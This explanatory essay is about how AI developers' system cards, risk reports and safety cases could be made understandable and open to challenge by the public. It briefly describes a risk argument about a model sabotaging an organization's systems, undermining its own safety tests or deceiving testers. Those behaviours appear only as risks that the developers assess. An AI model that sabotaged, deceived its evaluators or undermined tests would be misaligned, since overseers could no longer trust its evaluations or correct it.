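# Presenting AI safety arguments so that the public can understand and challenge them

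## What AI developers publish about safety, and who reads it

AI developers publish documents about what their models can do, what could go wrong with them and what precautions the developers have taken. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, publish a document of 80 to more than 300 pages with each major release. Anthropic also reports every few months on the risk from all its models together. Laws in California and the European Union now require some of this material, and the companies publish the rest voluntarily. Specialists write most of it, but most of the people with a stake in it belong to non-expert publics, meaning people who are affected by or interested in AI but lack training in it. This includes most journalists, legislators and campaigners.

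### Tests, cards and arguments

All of these documents rest on evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do under stated conditions. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, for instance, OpenAI removed an older model's last reply from past ChatGPT conversations and had the new model write its own. Software then labeled the new replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break the company's rule against harassment. The test's conditions limit what this figure covers. OpenAI left out conversations that went beyond text and those of users who had not let the company use their chats to improve its models, and it tested only one of the three GPT-5.6 models.

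A model card is a developer's description of a model's uses, test results and limits. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* of June 2024 reports that the model refused 96.4% of the toxic requests in one test set and wrongly refused 11.0% of the harmless ones.

A system card is usually longer. The developer publishes it with a release, and it covers the model together with its safeguards and safety tests. The GPT-5.6 card, for example, has a section on software that monitors the model as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer partway, which tests of the model alone would not detect. The AI Research Center points out in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026) that one organization may use the label for a whole application with all its parts, and another for a family of models plus the decision to release them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable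 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers a single model in two versions, Fable with extra safeguards and Mythos with some of them lifted. Anthropic ran some tests on one version and some on the other, so a reader has to check which version a score belongs to.

In a card, the developer lists what it found, and the reader is often left to work out what the findings add up to. A safety case has to explain this openly. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting, and it is common practice in nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) does not accept a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practices as a safety case. The developer has to argue for an outcome, namely that the system poses no unacceptable risk, and everyone assumes the system is unsafe until the argument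 convinces them otherwise.

The paper's own example is a chatbot open to anyone with a free account. The paper defines unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million per year that the chatbot causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The paper breaks that claim into a series of capabilities the model must lack and attaches test results to each. The argument expires once better prompting or further training has improved the model beyond a set margin, and the developer must then write a new case. The paper does not claim that this sketch would be good enough for a real system.

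For a real argument of roughly this shape, the sabotage chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February will do. The worry is that a model working inside a company or government might tamper with that organization's systems or decisions. Anthropic sets out four claims:

- Past experience and the way the company trains its models give little reason to expect dangerous goals.
- Tests of this model found none.
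- The model could not have undermined those tests.
- The model has limited ability to reason out of sight or to carry through long technical projects.

Anthropic then reviews its safeguards and eight ways harm might occur, and concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible." Someone who suspects that the model knew it was being tested can challenge the third claim and ask how much of the conclusion holds without it, which a table of scores would not let them do.

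That document is a risk report, the last of the types, in which a developer periodically argues how large the risks from its models are and why. In Anthropic's pilot report of October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the company's models as of that summer. The February 2026 report was the first under the company's current safety policy, and a new one is due every three to six months. Anthropic says these reports add to its system cards by assessing safeguards along with the models, covering models that only staff can use, and giving an overall verdict on each kind of risk. In August 2026 the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting on goals nobody intended) from "very low" to "low," as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

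### How the documents grew

*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, proposed model cards, "short documents" that would state what a model was for and how well it performed for different groups of people, for example by age, sex or skin type. Its two examples covered a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments, each built for one job. A general-purpose model has no such list of jobs, and developers responded by testing more and more things. OpenAI issued a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. Three years later the documents had reached the lengths below. "At least" means that the count is taken from the page where the last listed section begins.

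| Document | Developer | Date | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet model card addendum | Anthropic | June 2024 | 6, plus 2 of references |
| Risk report | Anthropic | February 2026 | at least 102 |
| Claude Mythos Preview system card | Anthropic | April 2026 | at least 245 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card | Anthropic | June 2026 | at least 316 |
| GPT-5.6 system card | OpenAI | July 2026 | 80 |
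| Risk report | Anthropic | August 2026 | 186 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card | Anthropic | September 2026 | at least 210 |

The first row makes the growth look a little larger than it was, because the six pages were an addendum to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, a fuller document from earlier that year. But the safety part of the addendum fits on one page, while the alignment chapter in the June 2026 card runs from page 98 to 216. Some of the added material has little to do with danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company withheld from general release, has nearly 40 pages on the model's possible welfare and a section on how it responds when someone repeatedly types "hi".

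Developers choose how long their safety documents are. OpenAI covered three models in 80 pages and opened with the six points it thought most important. By September Anthropic had cut its system card by about a third from the June peak and put a four-page summary at the front. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) gives the count for the August risk report.

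Developers also add new documents and revise old ones after publication, which page counts don't reflect. As of late 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists separate cards for cybersecurity, voice and image products, and the safety information on GPT-6.1 Terra is in an addendum to another model's card. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised its alignment section to add a caveat, missing from earlier downloads, that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

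### The readers

Companies choosing a supplier receive these documents as part of the sales package. Software testers study them for their methods. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) sets a card as a group exercise and warns that nobody can realistically expect to understand one in a few minutes. Even keen readers can run out of time. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, puts the June card at 319 pages, and the reviewer admits to skipping parts of it. Another LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, mainly explains one of the three risk arguments in the August report.

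Journalists have only hours to read a new safety report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most coverage of Anthropic's report led with the new misalignment rating, while a more serious admission about biological weapons was in the fourth section.

Safety cases have been intended for a narrower readership from the start. In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, which gives the public no role, the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator decides.

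### What the law requires, and for whom

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework, a company-wide policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that gives the model's intended uses, a summary of the catastrophic risk assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may include this information in a system card. Other information goes only to the state. Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the large ones also send it summaries of the risk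 from models they use internally.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to the Californian law, so it will also require the largest developers to publish a framework and transparency reports. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days in California.

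In the European Union, the AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories with the most powerful models must write a Model Report on each of those models, including their reasons for judging its risks acceptable. This report, which goes to the Commission's AI Office, is the closest thing to a compulsory safety case in the three regimes. Signatories must publish a summary of it only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. All three regimes let companies withhold some sensitive material from the public versions.

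So the law covers the disclosures better than the arguments. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic names a separate framework for complying with the Californian act and the European code. It produces its risk reports under its own safety policy, and wrote in February that it had not designed them to meet legal requirements in full. The fullest public argument about the safety of its models therefore depends largely on a policy that the company can change.

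### Intelligible and contestable

A document is intelligible if a reader can correctly restate the claim, the main reasons for it and its limits. It is contestable if a reader can find the step they doubt, check or dispute it, and get a reasoned answer that could change the document or the decision. Plain writing does not guarantee both.

On the safety page of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet addendum, Anthropic says that it tested the model for help with weapons, for hacking and for autonomous work, and that the model poses no risk of catastrophic harm. It says the model stayed below the company's thresholds, which are the levels of capability or risk at which a developer has said it will act. Anthropic states that it set numerical thresholds for these tests, but the page includes neither those numbers nor the model's scores. A legislator could repeat the conclusion accurately after one reading, but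 a biologist who doubted it would have no results to check.

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI compares the new model's forecast rate of rule-breaking with the old one's across many categories. It says it used a 10% significance level and did not correct for the number of comparisons. A statistician can immediately object that, at that level, about one comparison in ten would show a change by chance even if nothing had changed, but most other readers will not notice the problem.

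Four checks make the two ideas usable on any of these documents:

1. Can a reader restate the claim?
2. Can a reader find the evidence for it?
3. Can a reader say what would refute it?
4. Can a reader lodge an objection that gets an answer?

When Anthropic published its June 2026 card, the summary described alignment risk as "low," but the chapter it summarized concluded "very low." Anthropic corrected the summary 16 days later. Until then, anyone who read only the summary and repeated it accurately misreported the chapter's conclusion.

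The second and third checks distinguish an argument from a report of results. Evidence may exist but be unavailable to readers, as with the missing scores for Claude 3.5. The third check requires that a reader be able to name a defeater, a reason that, if true, would undermine a claim or the step that supports it. Proof that a model had deceived its testers would be a defeater for the sabotage argument.

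Most of these documents are weakest at letting readers challenge their arguments. SB 53 requires developers to give people a way to contact them but doesn't require them to reply on the substance. Anthropic's system cards send readers to the company's support page, and a footnote in OpenAI's sends them to the chat bubble on its help site. Outside reviewers, who assess a developer's safety argument without being employed by the developer, can get more information. One of them, METR, reviewed the short chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on Anthropic's responses to more than two dozen questions and on five passages missing from the public version. METR found that the chapter did not adequately support its conclusion.

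Even a member of Congress can have trouble getting safety details from an AI developer. Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Anthropic in August 2026 about security incidents involving its models and considered the reply insufficient. His follow-up letter, which his office published, lists his remaining questions, including which models and what period the company's review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether the three incidents it found were the only ones.

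## Finding out what readers need and testing drafts on them

A parent deciding whether a 13-year-old should use a chatbot has little use for the answers Representative Casar wanted from Anthropic. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) advise companies to first identify who will read a document and what those readers have to decide. Investors decide where to put money, governments make and enforce rules, and civil society groups campaign over a company's effects on people. One report is unlikely to serve them all, because some want to know about the model, others about the whole system, and others about the company.

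Allison-Hope and Wallace borrow the idea of material information from financial reporting to decide what a document should include. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to change what the main readers decide. By that test, benchmark scores may belong in a document for researchers or customers but probably matter little to an investor or a legislator. The advice is based on long experience with corporate sustainability reports, not on experiments. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has published draft disclosure recommendations and is a client of Allison-Hope's.

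A first attempt at applying their test to six kinds of reader might look like this:

| Reader | Decision | Information that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whether to rely on an answer about a medicine | How often the model gets such questions wrong |
| Parent | Whether a child may use the chatbot | How it responds when a child mentions self-harm |
| Legislator | Whether the law needs changing | Which risks only the company itself checks |
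| Journalist | What to report first | What has become worse since the last report |
| Investor | Whether to hold the shares | Recent incidents, and who on the board answers for them |
| Campaigner | Whether to oppose a use | Who could be harmed, and what nobody has tested |

These entries are guesses, and a developer's own guesses may be no better. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Kawakami and colleagues, which found that technical details in AI documents often did not match the decisions that regulators and civil society groups had to make. Some publishers already offer separate guides to the same material, as EvalEval's *How to use Evaluation Cards* does for researchers, policymakers, developers and the general public, but someone still has to find out what each group knows and wants.

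### The mental models method

Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) complain in *Our Mental Models Approach* that communicators usually ask technical experts what the public should hear, then pass the draft to staff or a committee who may know little about the intended readers. When readers miss the point, the communicators may blame them. The alternative they propose, which grew out of work at Carnegie Mellon University, starts from people's mental models, or working pictures of how something behaves. It has five steps, which could be applied, for example, to OpenAI's forecast of how often GPT-5.6 would break the rule against harassment.

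First, experts map what they know in an influence diagram, in which each factor is a node and an arrow means that knowing one factor should change the prediction of another. For the harassment forecast, arrows might run from what users ask to what the model tends to write, then to whether monitoring software stops the reply, and then to whether anyone gets hurt. In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff (2023) recommend talking to the audience about their goals and options before drawing the diagram, so that it covers only the science that matters to their decisions.

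Second, researchers interview people from the intended audience. They ask open questions, such as "What happens when you type something into a chatbot?", because a list of options would teach people the experts' vocabulary. Researchers can't assume that people understand even basic words the way experts do. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked US adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, and only about three in ten said chatbots (*What do Americans think AI is*, 2026). Nerlich (2025), in *Public engagement with AI*, points out that lay people may take "alignment" to mean making AI good or safe in general, while researchers often have specific technical problems in mind. Lay readers and researchers could therefore interpret a developer's report of "low alignment risk" as different claims.

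Interviews show that a belief exists but not how common it is, so the third step is a survey. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reports one that asked Americans what a chatbot does when it answers a prompt:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses which words should come next, from patterns it has learned | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
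| Passes the question to a human, who writes the answer | 6% |

The pollsters counted only the second answer as correct. Regular users did no better, at 27%.

Each of these beliefs could lead readers to misinterpret the harassment figure. Someone who pictures the model as a script may expect the company to delete the offending line, and so see any rate above zero as carelessness. Someone who pictures it as a database may expect the same question to get the same answer every time, and so think one clean test is enough. OpenAI would have to interview people to check whether they reason this way.

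The fourth step is to write a draft, which should build on what readers already have right, fill the gaps and correct the errors that matter. In this example, the draft might say, "The model writes a new reply each time, so the same question can get an acceptable reply today and an abusive one tomorrow. We therefore estimate how often abusive replies occur." The fifth step is to test the draft on people like its intended readers. The simplest test is to have them say aloud whatever comes to mind as they read, which shows where they stumble, what they look for and don't find, and where they take a sentence in a way the writer did not intend. The writer then revises and tests again.

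The evidence for the method is favorable but thin. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review based on a search in early 2014, found more than 100 papers that had applied it. Only 12 tested the finished communication against a different one. All 12 reported some benefit, most often in what readers knew. But only five assigned readers at random, only four tested the text specifically on its target audience, and each of the seven American studies had an originator of the method among its authors. Most of the other papers stopped before the method's last two steps, so they could show what people believed but not whether a better text would help.

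### When the experts are wrong

The method assumes that the experts' diagram is more accurate than the public's understanding. Critics say that experts make this assumption too readily and treat disagreement as ignorance, a habit known as the deficit model. Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northwest England, shows how damaging this habit can be.

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive cesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the British hills. Scientists and political leaders dismissed the effects as negligible. On June 20 the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and Wales, but only for three weeks, reasoning that lambs get rid of half their cesium every 12 days and that the soil would trap the rest. On July 24 it extended the ban indefinitely.

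The scientists had relied on research on lowland clay. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, cesium stays available to plant roots, so it kept moving from the soil into the grass and back into the lambs. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that the first restrictions covered more than four million sheep, about a fifth of the country's flock. The last restrictions ended in June 2012.

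The farmers did not know the chemistry of cesium either, but Wynne (1992), in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, found from long interviews that they knew a good deal the scientists needed. Officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley pastures for a while, but hill farms have little valley grass, and one farmer said it would be "reduced to a desert in days." When scientists fenced sheep into plots to test whether the mineral bentonite would bind the cesium, farmers warned that sheep used to open hillsides would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the trials for that reason.

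Many farmers also suspected that some of the cesium came from Sellafield, a nuclear complex close to the worst-affected area. The scientists replied that the mix of cesium isotopes clearly showed that it came from Chernobyl. When farmers were asked why they didn't believe this, they talked about a 1957 reactor fire at Sellafield and the secrecy that followed. They had asked the agriculture ministry for measurements taken in the high hills before the Chernobyl accident, but it had sent them figures from after the accident and from the coast. Officials later admitted that only about half the cesium came from Chernobyl. The rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire, so the farmers' suspicion was partly right.

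The scientists damaged farmers' trust by giving confident assurances that turned out to be wrong, and then by not admitting their mistakes. Farmers also saw for themselves how uncertain the measurements were. One described a session in which 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test, and the official then tested them again and got the number down to three. According to Nisbet, it helped to let farmers assist with the monitoring and discuss the results. Farmers also came to trust scientists from a local research institute who spoke plainly and were open about what they didn't know, though they never stopped mistrusting central government.

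Suppose the ministry had tested a leaflet in June 1986 by asking readers how long the restrictions would last. It would have marked "three weeks" as correct and counted a farmer who expected several years as misinformed. An AI developer can also mistake a sound doubt for a misunderstanding. If interviewees doubt that a laboratory test predicts how a model behaves in a school or a hospital, the interviewer should report this to the technical staff as a possible flaw in the safety argument before anyone tries to correct the interviewees. Clearer writing will not remove every doubt, since a reader may understand a risk rating and still distrust it because the company had to correct an earlier one.

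Still, some factual errors do leave people worse off. Householders can readily fix a problem with radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, but a study by Fischhoff and colleagues found people who thought it contaminated a home for years, like toxic waste. Someone who believes that has little reason to test for it. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff reject the deficit model too, and they want the interviews to correct the experts as well as the public. For example, food safety experts in Kenya could not see why farmers refused to dip poultry carcasses in disinfectant until a study found that shoppers feared the chemicals and did not want to buy the meat.

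Misconceptions about AI can also be corrected. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) compared 162 students' explanations of why language models produce false or strange text, before and after lessons in which they explored how such models are trained. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model searches the web, fell from 37 to 10. The students' understanding still fell short of an expert's.

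The answer key for such a study also needs checking. A chatbot connected to a search tool does look things up, so whether "it searches the web" is an error depends on the product. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists next-token prediction as a misconception, although it is the idea behind the only answer that the American pollsters accepted. Before correcting readers on points like these, a developer should show its diagram to experts who are likely to disagree with it.

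### What user studies of AI documents have found

Few researchers have tested AI documents on the people who are supposed to use them. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues first showed designs to ten experts in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, who all doubted that a non-expert would understand a standard model card. The researchers then interviewed 20 business and data analysts who used such models at work but had no formal training in the field. The card described a model that labels a sentence as positive or negative in tone. After exploring the card, almost half the analysts could not say correctly what the model did. Four thought it was a general tool for classifying text, and one thought the training data was the model. Three of those who answered correctly said they were guessing or unsure.

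The analysts then tried an interactive card, which stated the model's purpose first, cut the jargon and let them type in their own sentences. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to read and understand. But they all saw the standard card first and got a demonstration of the new one, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Some also came from clearer layout, definitions and warnings, which any developer could add to an ordinary document.

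The interactive card was much less helpful on safety. Only four analysts thought its features for testing ethically difficult cases could start a discussion. One analyst asked about the list of unintended uses, "how would I know what [is] unintended?" Another thought "bias" was a statistical term unrelated to discrimination. These people worked with data for a living, so a journalist or a parent would probably find such a section even harder to understand.

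Bogucka and colleagues ran a larger study with 235 participants, who included AI developers, compliance experts, and members of the public chosen to match the US population by age, sex and race. Each person worked with a short card about one AI system and a full impact report about another. Participants wrote an email for or against the system, so they had to use the information and not just rate it. Members of the public, for instance, wrote to the organization running a system either to thank it or to ask it to stop. With the card, all three groups finished faster and wrote better emails. However, the researchers had designed the card themselves. The systems were also simple, such as a license plate detector, so the results do not show that a card could convey a four-part argument about sabotage.

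Bogucka and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bracamonte and colleagues gave non-experts longer and shorter versions of a model card. Readers judged the longer versions less understandable, but the short version slightly lowered their trust in the AI. A developer that chose the version readers trusted most might therefore have picked a longer card that they found harder to understand.

### The British two-tier record

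Before deciding how to describe the algorithms that public bodies use, the UK government asked members of the public what they wanted to know. In April and May 2021 the research firm BritainThinks recruited 36 people, 32 of whom finished the study, for online tasks and group discussions about algorithms in parking, job recruitment and policing. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) reports that participants began with almost no idea that the public sector used algorithms. By the end they wanted all the information about these algorithms to be available somewhere, though few expected to read it unless something went wrong. They assumed that journalists and researchers would examine the details for them.

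The participants sorted the information into two tiers. Tier one describes the algorithm and its purpose, and explains how to learn more or ask a question. The participants wanted public bodies to tell the people affected about this, for instance with a sign or a letter. Tier two, which anyone could look up, adds information such as the data, the human oversight, the risks and the technical details.

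In November 2021 the UK government adopted two tiers in its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The first is for non-experts, and the second, according to the government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021), is for civil society groups, academics and the media. The standard was voluntary at first and later became mandatory for central government departments. Compliance was slow, and the register still had only 59 systems after that change, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*.

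A central register mainly provides information that people have to look up for themselves. BritainThinks had warned that this information alone was unlikely to change public knowledge or trust much, because few people would know to look for it, and that signs and letters would do more. For AI developers, the split between a short layer for everyone and a detailed one for people who check on others' behalf is worth copying, but the order of topics is not. These participants, who were thinking about parking and job interviews, ranked risks seventh of the ten items in tier two, and a safety document needs to cover risks earlier than that.

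### Testing whether readers understood

At the end of the BritainThinks study, participants rated their own understanding of its content at 7.9 out of 10 on average. This rating measures their confidence, so a developer who wants to know whether people have understood a document has to ask them to describe its content.

The conclusion of the sabotage chapter in Anthropic's February risk report would make a good test. Readers could go through the draft and answer four questions with the text still in front of them:

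1. In your own words, what is Anthropic claiming?
2. Where is the evidence that tests found no dangerous goals?
3. What discovery would most weaken the claim?
4. If you disagreed, how could you object, and would you get an answer?

Testers must write the scoring rules before anyone sees the answers. For the first question, a correct answer says that the risk is that the model tampers with an organization's systems or decisions, and that Anthropic thinks this risk is very small but real. "Anthropic says its AI is safe" is therefore wrong, while "Anthropic says the risk is very low, and I don't believe a word of it" is correct if it also names the risk. Two people should score each answer without knowing which draft the reader had.

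Multiple-choice questions are easier to mark. One question in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) asks how language models generate text, and the wrong options include copying text, using search engines and following strict rules. Because wrong options like these are drawn from what people really believe, the writer can see from the answers which misunderstanding to fix. The same test has a true-or-false question about whether language models need a lot of data to learn, which a reader would have a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Giving the questions to a second group that has not read the document shows how many people would have answered correctly anyway.

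Suppose 100 readers take the test and 70 restate the claim correctly. Another 100 would probably give a slightly different number, so the developer should report a range. A standard shortcut is to add two correct and two incorrect answers, which gives 72 out of 104, or 69.2%. The margin of error is then

1.96 × √(0.692 × 0.308 ÷ 104) = 0.089,

or about 9 percentage points either way. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 60% to 78%. As many as four in ten readers like these might misstate the claim. With only 20 readers, 14 of them correct, the interval would run from about 48% to 85%, which is too wide to show much. Small groups are still good for finding confusing sentences. The calculation also assumes that the readers are a fair sample of the intended audience, and a hundred of the developer's own employees would not be.

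The developer should set the pass mark before testing, because afterwards it will be tempting to accept 70%. A reasonable rule for the main claim is that at least 80 of 100 readers get it right, which puts the lower end of the confidence interval at about 71%. No research establishes this number, and the mark should be higher for a claim that people will act on directly, such as advice to parents. A second rule should limit how many readers come away with the most harmful misreading. For the sabotage chapter, the developer might reject any draft that leaves more than five readers in 100 thinking there is no risk. The developer should also calculate results separately for each important group, since an average of 80% could hide a score of 95% among investors and 65% among parents.

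A draft that gets 70 fails and goes back to the writer. The next version needs new readers, because the first group has already seen the questions. The developer should publish how many versions it tested. If it keeps testing drafts that are no better than the first, one may eventually pass by luck.

The developer should measure reassurance separately from understanding, for example by asking readers how worried they are about the risk before and after reading. The developer should not count a fall in worry as success, because understanding a document can reasonably make someone more worried. The developer should look out for a large group of readers who feel less worried but cannot say what the document claimed.

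Studies of explanations for AI outputs show why understanding and trust need separate ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated charts that explain an AI system's output, with and without an added written explanation. On a five-point scale, the written explanations raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. These are people's own ratings, so they don't show whether anyone understood more. Trust can also rise when it shouldn't. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues, with more than 1,500 participants, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's decisions even when they were wrong.

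To check whether the argument itself persuades readers, a developer can give half its test readers a version with a serious flaw, such as one that leaves out a key safety test. If the argument does persuade them, these readers should be less confident in the conclusion than the others. If both groups are equally confident, the tone is probably persuading them more than the evidence is. Afterwards, the developer must tell the participants which version had the flaw.

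## Setting out a safety argument so that each step can be disputed

Readers can notice a missing safety test only if they can see which claim depends on it, and system cards seldom show this.

### The parts of an argument

The usual way to lay out this kind of reasoning comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), he looked at how people defend claims in settings such as law courts, where formal logic seldom settles the matter. A speaker makes a claim and gives evidence for it. If a listener asks why the evidence supports the claim, the speaker has to give a reason, which Toulmin called a warrant. Writers tend to leave the warrant out because it seems obvious to them, but it is often the weakest part of the argument.

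The system card for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a short example. OpenAI gave the model's results on BBQ, a set of questions that tests for social stereotypes, but it never defined fairness, as Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, point out. With the missing parts filled in, the argument might run:

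- Claim: GPT-5 is fair.
- Evidence: its results on BBQ.
- Warrant: a model that avoids stereotypes on BBQ will treat people fairly in general.
- Assumption: the model did not see the BBQ questions and answers during training.

Anyone can dispute this warrant without access to the model. Khuu and colleagues cite research showing that BBQ needed extra questions to cover stereotypes specific to Korea, so a model could do well on the original test and still repeat those stereotypes. The assumption is harder for outsiders to check, because only OpenAI can search the training data. If the writer states the warrant and the assumption separately, readers can tell which one they can dispute themselves and which they have to ask the company about.

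In a longer argument, the main claim rests on sub-claims, which rest on evidence or on further sub-claims. The main claim in a safety case is that the system is acceptably safe. "Acceptably" involves a value judgment, which Kaas and Habli (2024) separate from the facts in *Assuring AI safety*. They give the example of an elevator whose cables are 100 times stronger than the load requires. Someone could accept that figure and still think the cables should be 1,000 times stronger. The writer should therefore state the threshold separately and say who chose it, so that people who know nothing about engineering can argue about how much safety they want.

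Kaas and Habli also describe the conclusion of a safety case as fallible knowledge, meaning someone can have good reasons to believe a system is safe and still be wrong. Developers should expect to revise their arguments, which is easier if they know which step each piece of evidence supports.

Even specialists skip steps in safety arguments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes a published outline of an AI safety case that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack," without explaining why the evidence is enough.

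### Diagrams, text and tables

Safety engineers often draw their arguments as diagrams. In Goal Structuring Notation, the best-known system, rectangles contain claims, parallelograms contain the strategy for breaking a claim into smaller ones, circles contain evidence, and ovals contain assumptions. Arrows show what supports what.

A diagram makes it easy to see how much of an argument depends on one part. When Khuu and colleagues used a similar notation to draw OpenAI's argument about chemical and biological weapons, half of the evidence was in a single branch about safeguards. Someone reading the card from start to finish could easily miss this.

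But each box in a diagram holds only a few words, and a large safety case needs many pages of boxes. Readers have to learn the symbols, and blind readers may get little from the arrows. A neat diagram can also hide a missing warrant. In Khuu and colleagues' fairness diagram, the box connecting the BBQ result to the conclusion is labeled "Benchmarking model biases", which describes what OpenAI did but doesn't explain why that was enough.

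In 2008 C. Michael Holloway, an engineer at NASA, proposed five ways to write a safety argument as text for people who find diagrams difficult: ordinary prose, structured prose, an outline, a layout like a mathematical proof and one resembling the programming language Lisp. The outline and the structured prose look the most useful for the public, but Holloway offered all five as preliminary ideas and did not test how well readers understood them.

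There is little experimental evidence on whether mapping an argument helps readers understand it. In 2010 the psychologists Christopher Dwyer, Michael Hogan and Ian Stewart gave students an argument either as text or as a map of linked boxes. Students who read the map remembered more but did not understand the argument any better. This result may not hold for legislators reading a safety case, because the participants were psychology students and the material was shorter and less technical.

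Until there is better evidence, numbered text is the sensible default for a public document. People can search it, quote it and write "I disagree with 3.2" in an email. A table works well for a few sub-claims of the same kind but is hard to follow when claims are nested several levels deep. A diagram can give an overview to people who want to check the whole argument, as long as its boxes use the same numbers as the text.

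### Tracing the claims in the GPT-5 card

Khuu and colleagues inferred from the GPT-5 system card the safety requirements that OpenAI seemed to be trying to meet. One researcher with experience in AI safety and another in machine learning marked every statement about what the system could or could not do, or what danger OpenAI had reduced. They then reviewed the list with an expert in safety-critical systems, in about ten hours of meetings over three weeks. They turned each claim into a requirement, merged similar ones and settled what ambiguous words meant. For instance, they had to decide whether a biased model counts as deceptive, which it doesn't under OpenAI's definition.

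They ended up with 74 claims and 22 requirements, none of which OpenAI had stated as such. Support for the requirements was very uneven. The one on chemical and biological capabilities had 29 supporting claims, while those on fairness and the ability to work in many languages had one each. OpenAI's statement about emotional dependence on the chatbot described research it intended to do, and the card contained no evidence readers could use to check the statement.

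The team also found that the amount of support varied within the best-supported topic. OpenAI discussed chemical and biological weapons together, but its argument on chemical weapons consisted of one assessment against a threshold plus the safeguards, while its argument on biological weapons had three further lines of argument. A reader who saw only the combined heading might assume that OpenAI had examined both dangers equally closely.

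Seven claims each supported the same eight requirements, and the researchers calculate that changing a single claim could affect as many as ten requirements. An objection to one test may therefore affect conclusions in other chapters, so readers need to see everything that depends on a claim.

These results need some caution because the researchers worded the requirements themselves and OpenAI never confirmed them. One requirement is that GPT-5 should have "little to no" chemical or biological capabilities, but OpenAI decided, as a precaution, to treat its GPT-5 reasoning model as highly capable in this area and relied on safeguards to make it safe to release. Another is that GPT-5 should "maximize" its ability to improve itself within a defined scope, although OpenAI assessed self-improvement as a danger. Khuu and colleagues recommend interviewing the people who write system cards to check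 such readings. They studied only one card in this depth, and they don't report how often they disagreed before their meetings. The number of claims is also a poor measure of an argument's strength, since one good experiment can outweigh ten poor ones.

Still, if three specialists had this much trouble working out what OpenAI was trying to show, a journalist has little chance of doing so. OpenAI could have listed the requirements itself.

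### A worked example: Claim 3

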